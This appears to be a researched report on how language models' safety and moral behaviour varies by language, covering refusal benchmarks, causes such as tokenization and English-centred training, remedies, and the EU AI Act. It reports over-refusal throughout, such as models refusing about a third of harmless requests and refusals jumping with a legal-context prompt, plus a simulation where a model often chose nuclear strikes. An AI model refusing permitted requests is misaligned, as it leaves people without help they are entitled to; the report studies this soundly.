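In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) of ETH Zurich measured both rates in 60 languages. They started with 200 harmful English requests and had language models write versions of them in the other languages. They also produced harmless twins of the requests by replacing only the words that made them harmful. To take an invented example, "How do I get a gun through airport security?" would become "How do I get baby milk through airport security?"

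Each of eight open models received an average of about 2,900 harmful and 490 harmless requests per language. These requests are weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones would be, because they all derive from the same 200 originals. Each cell below gives the harmful-answer rate, then the over-refusal rate, both in percent.

| Model | English | Polish | Czech | Greek | Lithuanian | Maltese |
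|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (27 billion) | 0.3 / 4.3 | 0.4 / 3.7 | 0.2 / 4.3 | 0.3 / 1.3 | 0.3 / 4.1 | 0.3 / 3.7 |
| gpt-oss (20 billion) | 0.2 / 36.3 | 0.2 / 35.2 | 0.1 / 33.2 | 0.3 / 29.9 | 0.5 / 30.0 | 1.1 / 20.2 |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion) | 6.0 / 4.1 | 2.7 / 3.5 | 5.0 / 1.3 | 3.0 / 1.7 | 5.4 / 2.8 | 5.4 / 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 8.0 / 0.7 | 6.0 / 5.5 | 1.7 / 6.3 | 10.2 / 2.9 | 1.6 / 12.0 | 2.9 / 6.9 |
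| Olmo 3.1 (32 billion) | 0.2 / 11.7 | 12.5 / 5.1 | 11.5 / 3.1 | 24.4 / 1.3 | 23.0 / 5.1 | 17.0 / 1.8 |
| Apertus (70 billion) | 5.3 / 15.2 | 19.5 / 3.5 | 12.4 / 5.9 | 10.0 / 6.3 | 8.6 / 7.7 | 14.1 / 1.6 |
| Apertus (8 billion) | 6.8 / 20.9 | 11.3 / 11.1 | 7.8 / 18.0 | 9.3 / 9.0 | 9.8 / 8.9 | 10.3 / 2.5 |
| Apertus 1.5 (8 billion) | 0.3 / 33.0 | 0.9 / 25.9 | 0.5 / 35.7 | 0.8 / 21.7 | 1.4 / 28.9 | 3.0 / 6.5 |

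On this test, Qwen3.5 does not show the old gap between languages. It gave harmful answers to fewer than one in 200 harmful requests in all six languages, and refused few harmless ones. Olmo still shows the gap, with a harmful-answer rate of 0.2% in English and 24.4% in Greek, so testing only in English would have missed the problem.

The pattern for Llama depends on the language. In Lithuanian it gave far fewer harmful answers than in English but refused 12% of harmless requests. In Greek it did slightly worse than in English on both counts, much like the model in the invented example. If every reply that isn't harmful counts as a refusal, and the two kinds of request are equally common, its overall refusal rate is the same in both languages:

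English: (92.0 + 0.7) / 2 = 46.35%

Greek: (89.8 + 2.9) / 2 = 46.35%

The gaps behind this are only about 2 points each, so they could partly be due to chance.

A model that gives more harmful answers in a smaller language may be worse at recognising harm in that language, or it may just refuse less of everything. A rough way to tell is to subtract the over-refusal rate from the share of harmful requests that did not get a harmful answer:

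separation = (100 − harmful-answer rate) − over-refusal rate

A perfect model would score 100, and one that refused at random would score about 0. The larger Swiss Apertus model scored 79.5 in English and 77.0 in Polish, so it distinguished harmful from harmless requests about equally well in both languages, though it refused less often in Polish. Olmo's score fell from 88.1 in English to 74.3 in Greek, so it was also worse at telling them apart in Greek. The formula gives equal weight to refusing a harmless request and answering a harmful one, although one error is often worse than the other.

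Reducing a model's harmful answers can also make it refuse more harmless requests. The harmful-answer rate in Polish fell from 11.3% in the earlier model of the same size to 0.9% in Apertus 1.5, while the over-refusal rate rose from 11.1% to 25.9%.

### How reliable are these rates?

The over-refusal figures are probably too high, because some of the harmless twins may not be harmless. Neuwinger and colleagues asked safety experts to check samples in 11 languages. The experts agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "benign" ones. When they rejected a "benign" label, it was often because they thought a softened or fictional request was still harmful.

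Bad labels don't explain all the refusals of harmless requests. In English, two experts agreed with 79 of the 80 labels they saw, but gpt-oss refused 36% of the harmless requests.

The evidence on Greek is weaker. The one Greek expert endorsed 22 of 40 labels and rated the naturalness of the wording at 3.4 out of 5, the lowest score of any language. Clumsy Greek could have contributed to Olmo's high harmful-answer rate, but Qwen3.5 almost never gave a harmful answer to the same requests. Nobody checked the Polish, Czech, Lithuanian or Maltese requests.

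The researchers used another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-safeguard, to grade the replies. Two graders from a different model family supported the main findings on a sample of 5,000 replies.

Some models behaved differently on a second set of 500 harmful requests, which had versions in 44 languages. On the first set, Gemma's harmful-answer rate was higher on the original English requests (6.5%) than on the versions in all languages (4.2% on average). On the second set, the rate was higher on the versions (3.2%) than on the originals (0.8%). Part of that increase may come from rewording rather than language, since paraphrases also raised the rates on this set. Qwen3.5 still gave almost no harmful answers, but its average over-refusal rate rose from 3.5% on the first set to 17% on the second. The first set alone is therefore not enough to judge how either model behaves in general.

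### Closed models and government tests

Most people use closed models, which developers run on their own servers. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) reports both kinds of error across 16 policy areas. It combines the results for Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, and gives no figures for Polish, Czech or Greek.

On Claude.ai, 99.53% of Fable 5.1's replies to harmful requests were harmless, and it refused 0.34% of harmless requests. When developers used the model without adding instructions, the figures were 94.67% and 0%. Anthropic grades these tests strictly. Many of the replies it marked as harmful discouraged drug use but gave too much detail about how to use drugs more safely.

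A low average limits how high the rate can be in any one of the seven languages. If each language had the same number of harmless requests and all the refusals of them on Claude.ai were in one language, that language's over-refusal rate would be 7 × 0.34% ≈ 2.4%. By the same reasoning, no language could have a harmful-answer rate above 7 × 0.47% ≈ 3.3%. Without added instructions, however, the limit for harmful answers is about 37%, which is too high to rule out a serious gap. These limits don't apply to languages that weren't tested.

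In its July study of Claude's values, Anthropic wrote that its system cards had already shown differences in how Claude handles sensitive requests across languages. The combined rates for Fable 5.1 can't show how large these differences are. Anthropic publishes separate test scores for languages such as Korean, Hindi and Yoruba in *Multilingual support*, but they exclude questions that went unanswered or that its safety classifiers blocked (up to 1.7% of the total), so they don't measure refusals.

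*HealMed* (2026) reports how often OpenAI and Google models refused to answer medical questions in nine languages, with 400 replies per language. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of the time, or about two replies out of 3,600, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash never refused. The older GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the time, or about 16 replies, 14 of which were in Swahili or Zulu.

Even no refusals in 400 replies doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. The highest rate that would still produce such a result at least 5% of the time is roughly

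3 / 400 = 0.75%

*HealMed* also counted only explicit refusals that gave no useful information. A reply that offered one general sentence and told the patient to see a doctor would probably not have counted.

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led a larger joint test by governments, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). One aim was to find out whether test results change with the language. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the participating institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages and covered five categories of harm. The other participants were Australia, Canada, the European Union, Kenya, South Korea and France, the only EU country to take part under its own name.

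The Forum, an industry body, accepts that safety training can be less effective outside English, particularly in languages with little data. The results for Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss show that this is avoidable, at least for direct requests like those in the ETH Zurich test.

### Legal and moral questions

Testing a model with requests for weapons or malicious software shows little about how it responds to a tenant who wants to fight an eviction. Krasnodębska and colleagues' test had a category for specialised advice, but their example of that category was advice on circumventing the law.

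*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) comes closer. It tests small models that courts could run on their own computers, and compares their refusals of the same requests with and without an introduction that mentions a supreme court. The requests, 200 for each of five topics, are supposed to be harmless but touch on subjects such as violence, sex and crime. They were given in English, French and German.

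Averaged over the five topics, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters refused 17% of the French requests and 16% of the German ones without the legal introduction. With it, the model refused 46% in French and 52% in German. This 6-point gap is probably more than chance with 1,000 requests per language. Gemma and Apertus also refused significantly more often with the introduction in both languages, though the effect on Apertus was much weaker in German. Qwen 3 refused almost no requests.

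Some of the refusals may have been right. The requests come from a collection called OR-Bench, and Neuwinger and colleagues' grader classified about 20% of the supposedly harmless requests as harmful. That could explain Llama's refusal rate without the introduction, but not the jump to around half. A Czech court using a small model to summarise criminal files could face the same problem, and a general test of refusals in Czech would not reveal it.

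No published study appears to compare how often models send people to a lawyer instead of answering, or decline to take a side on a moral question, in English and in Polish, Czech or Greek. Mistral refused to answer 42% of the Swiss ballot questions in Romansh, which shows that differences between languages can be large, though Romansh is a far smaller language than Polish, Czech or Greek.

Referrals to lawyers could be more common in either English or a smaller language. A model with little knowledge of Greek law might refer Greek speakers more often, and with good reason. But Claude expressed the most caution in English, so it might refer English speakers more often.

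A test of legal questions would need to separate replies that give the rule, replies that give it and also recommend a lawyer, and replies that only recommend a lawyer. A tenant who has three days to respond to an eviction notice is no better informed after the last kind of reply, but a simple count of refusals could miss it because the model did reply. If 5% of English replies and 10% of Polish ones only recommended a lawyer, a researcher would need about 430 questions in each language for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

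A model can reasonably decline to take a side on a moral question. Many people would prefer a chatbot to set out the arguments about abortion and leave the conclusion to them. But if a model does this in English and gives its own verdict in Polish, only the Polish speaker is exposed to its opinion. A test for this inconsistency should ask directly for the model's view in both languages, because the model would have no reason to refuse a request to explain the debate.

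## Causes of the differences and possible remedies

A model may answer differently in two languages because it learned from less text in one of them, or from text with different content. Its tokenizer may split the words of one language into smaller pieces. Its post-training may have been mostly in English, it may reason in another language before replying, or it may search different web pages. Several of these causes can affect the same reply, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another. Some remedies can make answers more consistent by replacing ones that were correct locally.

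### Too little text, or different text

A model learns what a word means from the sentences around it. If it has seen far more English sentences about murderers than Czech ones, its Czech associations will be less reliable. Czech writers may also discuss a subject differently from English ones, which should produce a consistent slant rather than the errors expected from a shortage of text.

Early evidence on Czech mostly points to errors. In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) tested XLM-R, a multilingual model that represents text as numbers and does not write replies. They put verbs into ten questions, such as "Should I [verb]?", and found the direction in which the model's numbers varied most from verb to verb. This direction ran roughly from bad (−1) to good (1), so they used it to score other sentences.

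XLM-R's scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.86 in English but only 0.74 in Czech. A Czech-only model, trained on 80 GB of Czech text compared with XLM-R's 4.4 GB, reached 0.81. None of the ratings came specifically from Czech speakers, so the Czech-only model was closer to general opinion but not necessarily to Czech opinion. A Chinese-only model did worse than XLM-R in Chinese (0.80 against 0.86), so a single-language model is not always better.

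The researchers then scored Czech and German film subtitles and their English counterparts, and read the 500 pairs with the largest gaps for each language. Most of these gaps seemed to come from misread words. XLM-R gave good scores to Czech sentences containing *vrah* (murderer), possibly because it resembles the Russian word for doctor, and to any sentence containing *páčidlo* (crowbar). It scored *štědrý* (generous) as bad. In German, it gave "Pures Gift" (pure poison) 0.65, probably because it took *Gift* for the English word, while the English translation got −0.69. An automated comparison would have counted all of these as differences in moral judgment.

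The amount of text available in a language may affect how accurately current chatbots represent its speakers' values. In *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) put 94 questions from the World Values Survey to GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o in 21 pairs of country and language, including Greek and Serbian but not Polish or Czech. They told the models to answer as a citizen of the country and compared the answers with the survey averages. A language's share of websites, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 72% of the variation in GPT-4 Turbo's error rates and 44% in GPT-4o's.

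The way errors were counted may exaggerate this link. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the survey average by at least 50% of that average. On a scale from 1 to 10, a one-point miss is therefore an error when the average is 2 (1/2 = 50%) but not when it is 8 (1/8 = 12.5%). On questions about whether something like divorce can be justified, averages tend to be low in many of the countries whose languages have little text online, so the same miss would count as an error more often in those languages.

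Training text in one language can also affect how a model handles another. *Double Trouble* (2026) compares models trained only on English with models trained on English and one of eight other languages. In all 32 comparisons, the second language changed how the model related English concepts to each other, and the change was larger than the difference between two English-only training runs. The change is in the model's internal representations and may or may not alter its judgments.

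The amount of text available in a language can't fully explain the differences. On the Swiss ballot questions, Llama's largest shift was in Italian, which has vastly more text than Romansh. Gemini labelled EU laws about as well in Maltese as in English, even though Maltese has much less text.

The obvious remedy is more training text in the language, and Poland and Greece have models built this way. On the Greek bar exam, the Greek model Krikri nearly matched a much larger Gemma model but fell well short of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Polish model Bielik came close to GPT-4.1 on the appeal chamber's knowledge test but did far worse on the written judgment. Both models were small, so these results don't show what the same text would add to one of the largest models. The Czech-only model in the subtitle study can't write replies.

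### How a sentence becomes tokens

A tokenizer splits text into tokens before a language model processes it. Many tokenizers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, and repeatedly join the two neighbouring units that occur together most often in a sample of text, until their list of tokens reaches a set size. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while many Polish and Greek words remain split into several.

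| Language | Sentence | Characters | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | The tenant can terminate the lease. | 35 | 35 |
| Polish | Najemca może wypowiedzieć najem. | 32 | 34 |
| Greek | Ο μισθωτής μπορεί να καταγγείλει τη μίσθωση. | 44 | 81 |

Such a tokenizer can produce at most one token per byte. The Greek sentence starts with more than twice as many bytes as the English one because each Greek letter takes two bytes. The Polish sentence starts with about as many bytes as the English one and ends up with more tokens only because the tokenizer joins its bytes into shorter pieces. Real counts depend on the tokenizer, but suppose it keeps every English word whole, splits *wypowiedzieć* ("terminate") into four pieces and splits the other three Polish words into two each. Including the full stop, the English sentence then takes 7 tokens and the Polish one 11.

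Text that takes more tokens costs more to process, and less of it fits within a model's limit. In *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) had to drop Arabic from a test of moral dilemmas because replies from ChatGPT and Llama 2 broke off at the 4,000-token limit. Short tokens may also be harder to learn from, since the same token appears in many unrelated words.

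OpenAI has tried to remedy this with a tokenizer that handles other languages better. According to Kazemi and colleagues, the tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o cut a Hindi sample from 90 tokens to 31, while it reduced the token count for English text by a factor of only 1.1. They also found that, between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, error rates in languages with little text online fell by about 10 points relative to those in other languages. The tokenizer may have helped, but the two models probably also differ in their training data.

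Token counts might explain why a reply is shorter or less accurate in Greek, but not why it would be more conservative. A better tokenizer has little downside for legal accuracy, because more of a statute fits within the model's token limit.

### Post-training mostly in English

If developers train a model on human preferences mainly with English examples, the effects may only partly carry over to other languages. OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-4 technical report that most of its alignment data was in English and that it had designed its safety measures from a US-centric point of view. Incomplete transfer is one possible explanation for why, in the abortion experiment, GPT-4 was much more liberal than GPT-3.5 in English but only slightly more liberal in Polish.

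*Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* provides the best evidence against this explanation. It tested 15 models on 239 statements from European voting-advice websites in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, then kept the six models whose answers were most consistent when the wording changed. Overall, these models' political positions did not differ significantly between English and the other languages, though their support for environmental protection was stronger in German, Spanish and Italian.

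Such agreement could be a coincidence, so the researchers changed the opinions of two small models and checked in which languages the answers changed. They used direct preference optimisation, which shows a model a preferred and a rejected answer and makes the preferred one more likely. They trained the models to agree or disagree with statements from English-language party manifestos, using 20,000 examples each for a left-wing and a right-wing version. The answers shifted together in all five languages, whereas only the English answers should have changed if the models had held separate opinions in each language. The clearest exception was the right-wing version of Llama 3.1, whose support for the welfare state differed significantly between languages.

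The result may not extend to smaller languages or to refusals. Olmo 3.1 gave far more harmful answers in Greek than in English, so whatever limits harmful answers in English works less well in Greek. A model can apply a learned opinion in any language it understands, but it must recognise that a request is harmful before refusing it, and Olmo 3.1's Greek may be too weak for that.

An older experiment that included Greek seems to show that opinions are stored separately. In *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) gave a small model, mT5, further training in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian, then tested its answers to 237 survey questions in 13 languages, including Greek and two of the training languages, Farsi and Korean. Training on 2,000 sentences from news articles or Wikipedia changed 7% to 35% of the answers, and the same amount of text from the Bible or the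 Quran changed 9% to 43%.

Within each test language, mostly the same answers changed regardless of the training language, and only 14% of the changes occurred with just one training language. But the answers that changed differed between test languages, which would be surprising if the model had one set of opinions for all of them. A simpler explanation is that the model was uncertain about different answers in each language. It had only 0.3 billion parameters and had to choose between two words, so a little training of any kind could change an uncertain answer. The experiment also provides little evidence about how chatbots acquire their values, because the training taught the model to fill in missing text rather than to follow people's preferences.

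The remedy for post-training that relies too heavily on English is preference data from Polish, Czech and Greek speakers. If preferences learned in Polish transfer to other languages as easily as those learned in English did, this data would also change the model's answers in Czech and English, and a developer could not adjust one language at a time. The data could also reward bad legal advice. GPT-4.1's written judgment in the Polish exam initially impressed even the expert committee, although it contained a made-up legal problem. Volunteers without legal training would probably have preferred it to a correct but duller answer.

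### Reasoning in one language and answering in another

Researchers who study how models work internally have often proposed that a model processes text in three stages. In the summary given in *When Meanings Meet* (2026), the model maps the input language to concepts that all its languages share, processes those concepts, and maps the result to the output language.

Researchers disagree about whether the shared concepts are English. *LinguaMap* (2026) cites several studies in which models such as Llama 2 formed English-like representations in their middle layers, even when neither the question nor the answer was in English. But the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same shared processing in models trained on equal amounts of each language, or on French, German, Arabic and Chinese without English. English may therefore dominate the shared concepts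 in many models without being necessary for them.

Other tests suggest that models also come to process languages differently. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) examines how Llama 3.1 represents the difficulty of a problem. A simple detector trained on the model's early layers in one language also worked well in other languages, but one trained on deeper layers worked well only in the language it was trained on. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), the correct answers to mathematics problems emerged through similar steps in every language, but earlier and more reliably in languages with more available text. Neither test involved values or law.

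Shared concepts across languages make it harder to explain why judgments differ. The reasoning that many models now write out before they reply may be part of the cause. Each word of this reasoning influences the next, so a small difference between Polish and English wording could grow into a different conclusion.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes an experiment that separates the language of the prompt from the language of the reasoning. In a simulation, a Claude Sonnet model decided whether to launch a nuclear strike.

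| Launch rate | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in English | 93% | 37% |
| Prompt in Japanese | 80% | 7% |

Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, provide a way to summarise such a table. They change one language at a time and average the size of the changes:

effect of prompt language = (|80 − 93| + |7 − 37|) / 2 = 21.5 points

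effect of reasoning language = (|37 − 93| + |7 − 80|) / 2 = 64.5 points

In this simulation, the reasoning language mattered three times as much as the prompt language. Li and colleagues found that it mattered about twice as much in their experiment on everyday moral conflicts. They used 847 English stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 stories adapted from a Chinese test. Nine models judged each story in English and in Chinese, and reasoned in both languages for each version. Changing the reasoning language shifted the verdicts by 7.2 percentage points on average, and changing the story language shifted them by 3.5.

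In one story, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and supported them in Chinese.

Li and colleagues told the model that it was a native Chinese speaker who thinks only in Chinese, which encourages it to play a role as well as change language. The prompt in the nuclear experiment specified only the language, and the effect was still large, so role-play is probably not the full explanation. However, the instruction to reason at length also had an effect, as the launch rate in English was 93% with it and 40% without it.

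If the reasoning language causes much of the difference, a developer could have the model always reason in English and translate the answer. In the simulation, this would shrink the gap between English and Japanese users from 86 points (93 − 7) to 13 (93 − 80), but the model would then launch at least 80% of the time for everyone. Always reasoning in Japanese would leave a larger gap of 30 points but lead to far fewer launches, so the most consistent option here is clearly not the best one.

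In *MET*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tried the opposite remedy by having three small models reason in the user's language (English, Chinese, Spanish, Korean, Hindi or Malay). Native speakers checked that each dilemma suited its setting, for example by replacing Amazon with a Korean company. The models first chose relevant moral principles from a list of 37, then judged an action from the viewpoint of a described character.

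Prompting alone raised one model's average score by 0.8 points and lowered the other two models' scores by 0.5 and 3.5 points. The researchers then trained each model on its own explanations that had led to correct answers. This raised scores on the adapted dilemmas by 3.7 points on average but did less to reduce the differences between languages. For the smaller Qwen model, the gap between the three languages with more text and the three with less fell only from 10.7 points to 9.7.

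### Different judgments, similar reasoning

A model that reaches different verdicts in two languages may still reason in much the same way. Khandelwal and colleagues asked models to resolve dilemmas and then choose the four most important of 12 considerations for each. The models scored high for moral reasoning in both English and Russian, but their answers to the dilemmas differed significantly between the two languages.

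Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this split on a larger scale in *One Model, Many Morals*. The current version of the paper covers 13 open models, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Russian is the closest of these languages to Polish and Czech, and none is close to Greek.

The researchers used two sets of moral questions written in English and one written in Chinese, and translated each into the other languages. A fourth set, UniMoral, contains dilemmas and judgments collected separately from speakers of each language. If models simply did best in the questions' original language, English should have lost its lead on the Chinese set and on UniMoral.

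On the Chinese set, Russian came first with a score of 0.51, and English was still slightly ahead of Chinese. These scores mean little, since guessing would also give about 0.5. On UniMoral, English led clearly:

| | English | Spanish | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with speakers' majority judgment (weighted F1, 0–1) | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

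Weighted F1 calculates a score for each possible answer and averages them according to how common each answer is. If two answers were equally common and a model always gave the same one, it would score 0.67 on that answer and 0 on the other, for an average of

0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0 ≈ 0.33

The Hindi score of 0.32 is about what a model would get by repeating one answer, so it may reflect a failure to do the task in Hindi rather than a different moral outlook. UniMoral also uses a different set of 194 dilemmas for each language, so some sets may be harder than others. This avoids the problem of translation, but it also means UniMoral can't measure consistency across languages.

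To compare the reasoning, the researchers had Llama 3.3 classify explanations by ethical theory. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences, was the most common in every language except Hindi, at 38% to 56% of explanations. In Hindi, the most common was deontology, which stresses duties and rules, at 38%. An expert who labelled the stages of reasoning in 40 explanations agreed well with Llama (kappa 0.73 in English and 0.68 in Hindi).

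Farid and colleagues conclude that language changes a model's judgments more than its reasoning. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the scores for judgments cover all 13 models, while the explanations come only from the largest Qwen3.5 model, which had the best average score. Its judgments may also have been more consistent than the other models'. The categories for the explanations are also broad, so two replies can both refer to consequences but reach opposite verdicts because one gives more weight to a mother's distress and the other to her son's freedom.

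The researchers also searched the training data of OLMo 2, an open and mainly English model, for passages that matched its replies word for word. Only about 3% of the tokens in its English replies matched, and the share was similarly low in the other languages, so the model was not copying moral verdicts from websites. Most of the matching documents were in the language of the reply (97% for English and 85% for Spanish), as expected, because a Spanish phrase rarely occurs word for word in an English document. The researchers caution that a match does not show that a document caused a judgment.

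### Web search in different languages

Chatbots with web search can also give different answers in different languages because they read different pages. The model turns the question into search terms and writes its reply partly from the pages it finds. If a Polish woman in Prague asks in Polish about Czech unemployment benefit, Polish search terms may lead to pages about benefits in Poland or to old forum posts by other Poles, while Czech terms are more likely to lead to the Czech labour office's website.

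Retrieved text can greatly affect a model's answers, as it did when GPT-4o mini could search the Polish Civil Code for exam answers. But the exam questions were all in Polish, so the result doesn't show how much search makes answers differ between languages. Search also can't explain differences in tests where the model had no web access, such as the abortion experiment.

Researchers could adapt Li and colleagues' design by varying the language of the question and of the retrieved pages separately. If the answer changes with the language of the pages, the developer should fix the search, for example by having the model search in the official language of the country concerned, whatever language the user writes in. An English speaker in Prague would then get an answer based on Czech sources. This is the only remedy that should directly improve local legal accuracy, provided the model identifies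 the right country and reads the current version of the law.

### Written criteria and training for agreement

Developers can also try to reduce differences without knowing their cause, for example by giving the model detailed written criteria. In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (February 2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues asked ten models whether answers to questions on public issues expressed acceptable values. The test contains 4,750 questions with answers in 14 languages, none of them a smaller European language. The models judged the answers once with only a short definition and once with a rubric, a checklist that included missing viewpoints, invented facts and insults.

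With the rubric, the accuracy gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro's best and worst languages narrowed from 16.3 points to 10.6. Part of each gap is due to chance. Even if the model were equally good in all 14 languages, with about 340 questions in each, its best and worst scores would typically differ by about 8 points without the rubric and 7 with it. The rubric therefore removed much of the gap that chance doesn't explain.

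The gap narrowed for seven of the ten models but widened for Qwen3.5 Plus (from 13.4 points to 17.7), Kimi K2.6 (from 9.4 to 13.0) and GLM-5.1 (from 11.6 to 18.9). The average gap across all ten fell only from 16.5 points to 14.7.

The rubric also made some models too strict, because an answer failed if it missed a single item on the list. GPT-5.2 accepted 92% of the acceptable answers without the rubric and 37% with it. The questions differed between languages, so the test measures how much a model's accuracy varies between languages, not whether it judges the same question the same way in each.

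Another possible remedy is to train a model to represent sentences with the same meaning similarly in every language. Hämmerl and colleagues examined a version of XLM-R trained this way on translated sentence pairs. Its moral scores correlated much more closely across languages than those of their own version, and the researchers concluded that the training had more or less erased cultural differences. The correlation between the Czech scores and people's ratings also rose, from 0.74 to 0.85. Such training improves a model that confuses murderers with doctors, but it may not improve answers to questions on which Czechs and Americans reasonably disagree.

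A model can also compare its own answers across languages after training. Fu and Lu (2026), in *When Languages Disagree*, had a model translate a question, judge the proposed answer in several languages and, if the verdicts conflicted, reconsider them using all the explanations. This raised a Qwen model's accuracy by 1 to 6 points on six tests of reasoning, reading and knowledge. Taking a majority vote across languages was much less reliable, and on a test of cause and effect it lowered accuracy from 59% to 49%.

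Fu and Lu also report better agreement between languages, but their agreement figures for stronger models are hard to reconcile with their accuracy figures. GPT-4.1 was right 94.6% of the time on a story test, so its verdicts in two languages should have matched on at least 89% of items (100 − 2 × 5.4). That implies a kappa of about 0.78 or more, but they report 0.29. The gains in accuracy are therefore better evidence for the method than the gains in agreement.

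### What the remedies could cost in legal accuracy

None of these tests measured whether a remedy made answers about Polish, Czech or Greek law more or less accurate. The likely risks differ.

| Remedy | Most relevant result | Main risk for local law |
|---|---|---|
| Reason in English, then translate | Would cut the gap in the nuclear simulation from 86 points to 13 | Blurs local legal terms and may bring in US law |
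| Train or prompt for agreement | Fu and Lu: accuracy up 1 to 6 points, but voting sometimes harmful | Wrong answers in other languages outweigh a correct local one |
| Add local preference data | English preferences moved all five languages tested | Raters may reward persuasive errors |
| Build a national model | Krikri nearly matched a much larger Gemma model | A smaller model may know less law and assume its home country |

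Translation can remove distinctions that matter in law. In Polish, a shopper who returns an online purchase uses *odstąpienie* (withdrawal from the contract), while a tenant who gives notice uses *wypowiedzenie*. An English speaker might say "cancel" for both, although the rules and consequences differ. If the model drops the country when translating the question, it may also describe American law, as models often did when Wang and Suresh asked about rights in English without naming a country. Translation also can't supply knowledge the model lacks. In the Saudi test, models did badly on the local data protection law in both languages.

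Agreement is dangerous when only one language has the right answer. Suppose a model answers a yes/no question about Polish tenancy law correctly 80% of the time in Polish and 40% of the time in each of four other languages, because an outdated rule is common in their texts. If the errors are independent, a majority of the five answers will be correct with a probability of

0.8 × 0.525 + 0.2 × 0.179 ≈ 0.46

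Here 0.525 is the chance that at least two of the other four answers are right, and 0.179 is the chance that at least three are. Voting would give every user the same answer but cut accuracy for Polish speakers from 80% to 46%. Having the model review its answers might work better than a vote, if it detects that the Polish explanation cites the current statute.

A national model avoids this problem but may be less useful to people who cross borders. A Polish model could easily apply Polish law when a worker in Prague asks about a dismissal, and a Greek model could apply Greek law to a question from a tenant in Nicosia.

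For statements of law, it is safer to identify the country, retrieve the current statute in its official language, reason with the original legal terms and translate only the reply. A developer can then check whether the answers agree and whether they are right. This approach can't settle value judgments, such as whether an adult daughter should take in her sick father, because there is no official text to check them against.

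## What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act does not require developers to make a chatbot give the same answers, or equally good ones, in every language. The Act, the EU's main law on AI, entered into force in August 2024. Some of its duties could expose gaps between languages, but the most relevant ones do not apply yet and cover only high-risk systems. These are AI systems that are used for a purpose on the Act's list of sensitive uses or that serve a safety function in regulated products.

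Most duties fall on providers, which develop an AI system or model and offer it under their own name. Others fall on deployers, such as a court or company that uses a system in its work. People who use a chatbot for private purposes have no duties.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to its preamble, the technical standards for high-risk systems were late and member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. Lawmakers therefore postponed the high-risk duties, most of which had been due in August 2026. The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

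| Applies from | Rules |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Banned practices; staff training in AI |
| 2 August 2025 | General-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Telling people that they are talking to an AI; fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk systems on the list of sensitive purposes |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk systems in regulated products |

The omnibus also relaxed the rule on staff training. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they must take measures to support that understanding. A court could use such training to warn its judges that a tool performs worse in Czech, but the rule does not require this.

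Providers of high-risk systems could already, under strict conditions, process sensitive personal data such as ethnic origin to find and correct biases. The omnibus also extended this permission to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. This permission does not require anyone to look for language gaps, and developers rarely need it for that purpose because they can write paired questions without anyone's personal data.

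### The high-risk duties and language

Deman (2026) identifies five articles of the Act as most central to bias in high-risk systems. They cover risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy, and the right to an explanation of a decision. None of them mentions language. The Act mentions it elsewhere, mainly in rules about paperwork. For example, a provider must translate its declaration that a high-risk system complies with the Act into a language that national authorities easily understand.

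A duty to test a system in Czech or Greek has to be inferred from more general wording, and the rules on data are the best basis for it. The current text, as given in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires data sets to take account of the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the provider intends the system to be used. Inferring the duty from this wording is a modest interpretation, because the setting of a Czech court plainly includes the Czech language and Czech law.

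The EU AI Act requires a provider to consider the setting where a tool will be used, but only "to the extent required by the intended purpose", so a company that sells a tool only to Czech courts does not have to make it work in Greek. Even with suitable Czech data, the tool may be less accurate in Czech than a similar tool is in English.

Many companies build on another firm's model instead of training their own. If developing a system involves no training, Article 10 applies only to the data used to test it. The provider of a court tool would still need test cases that suit Czech courts, and these could reveal errors that an English test would miss. It is less clear whether a company that connects another firm's model to a Czech legal database must also examine the text used to train that model.

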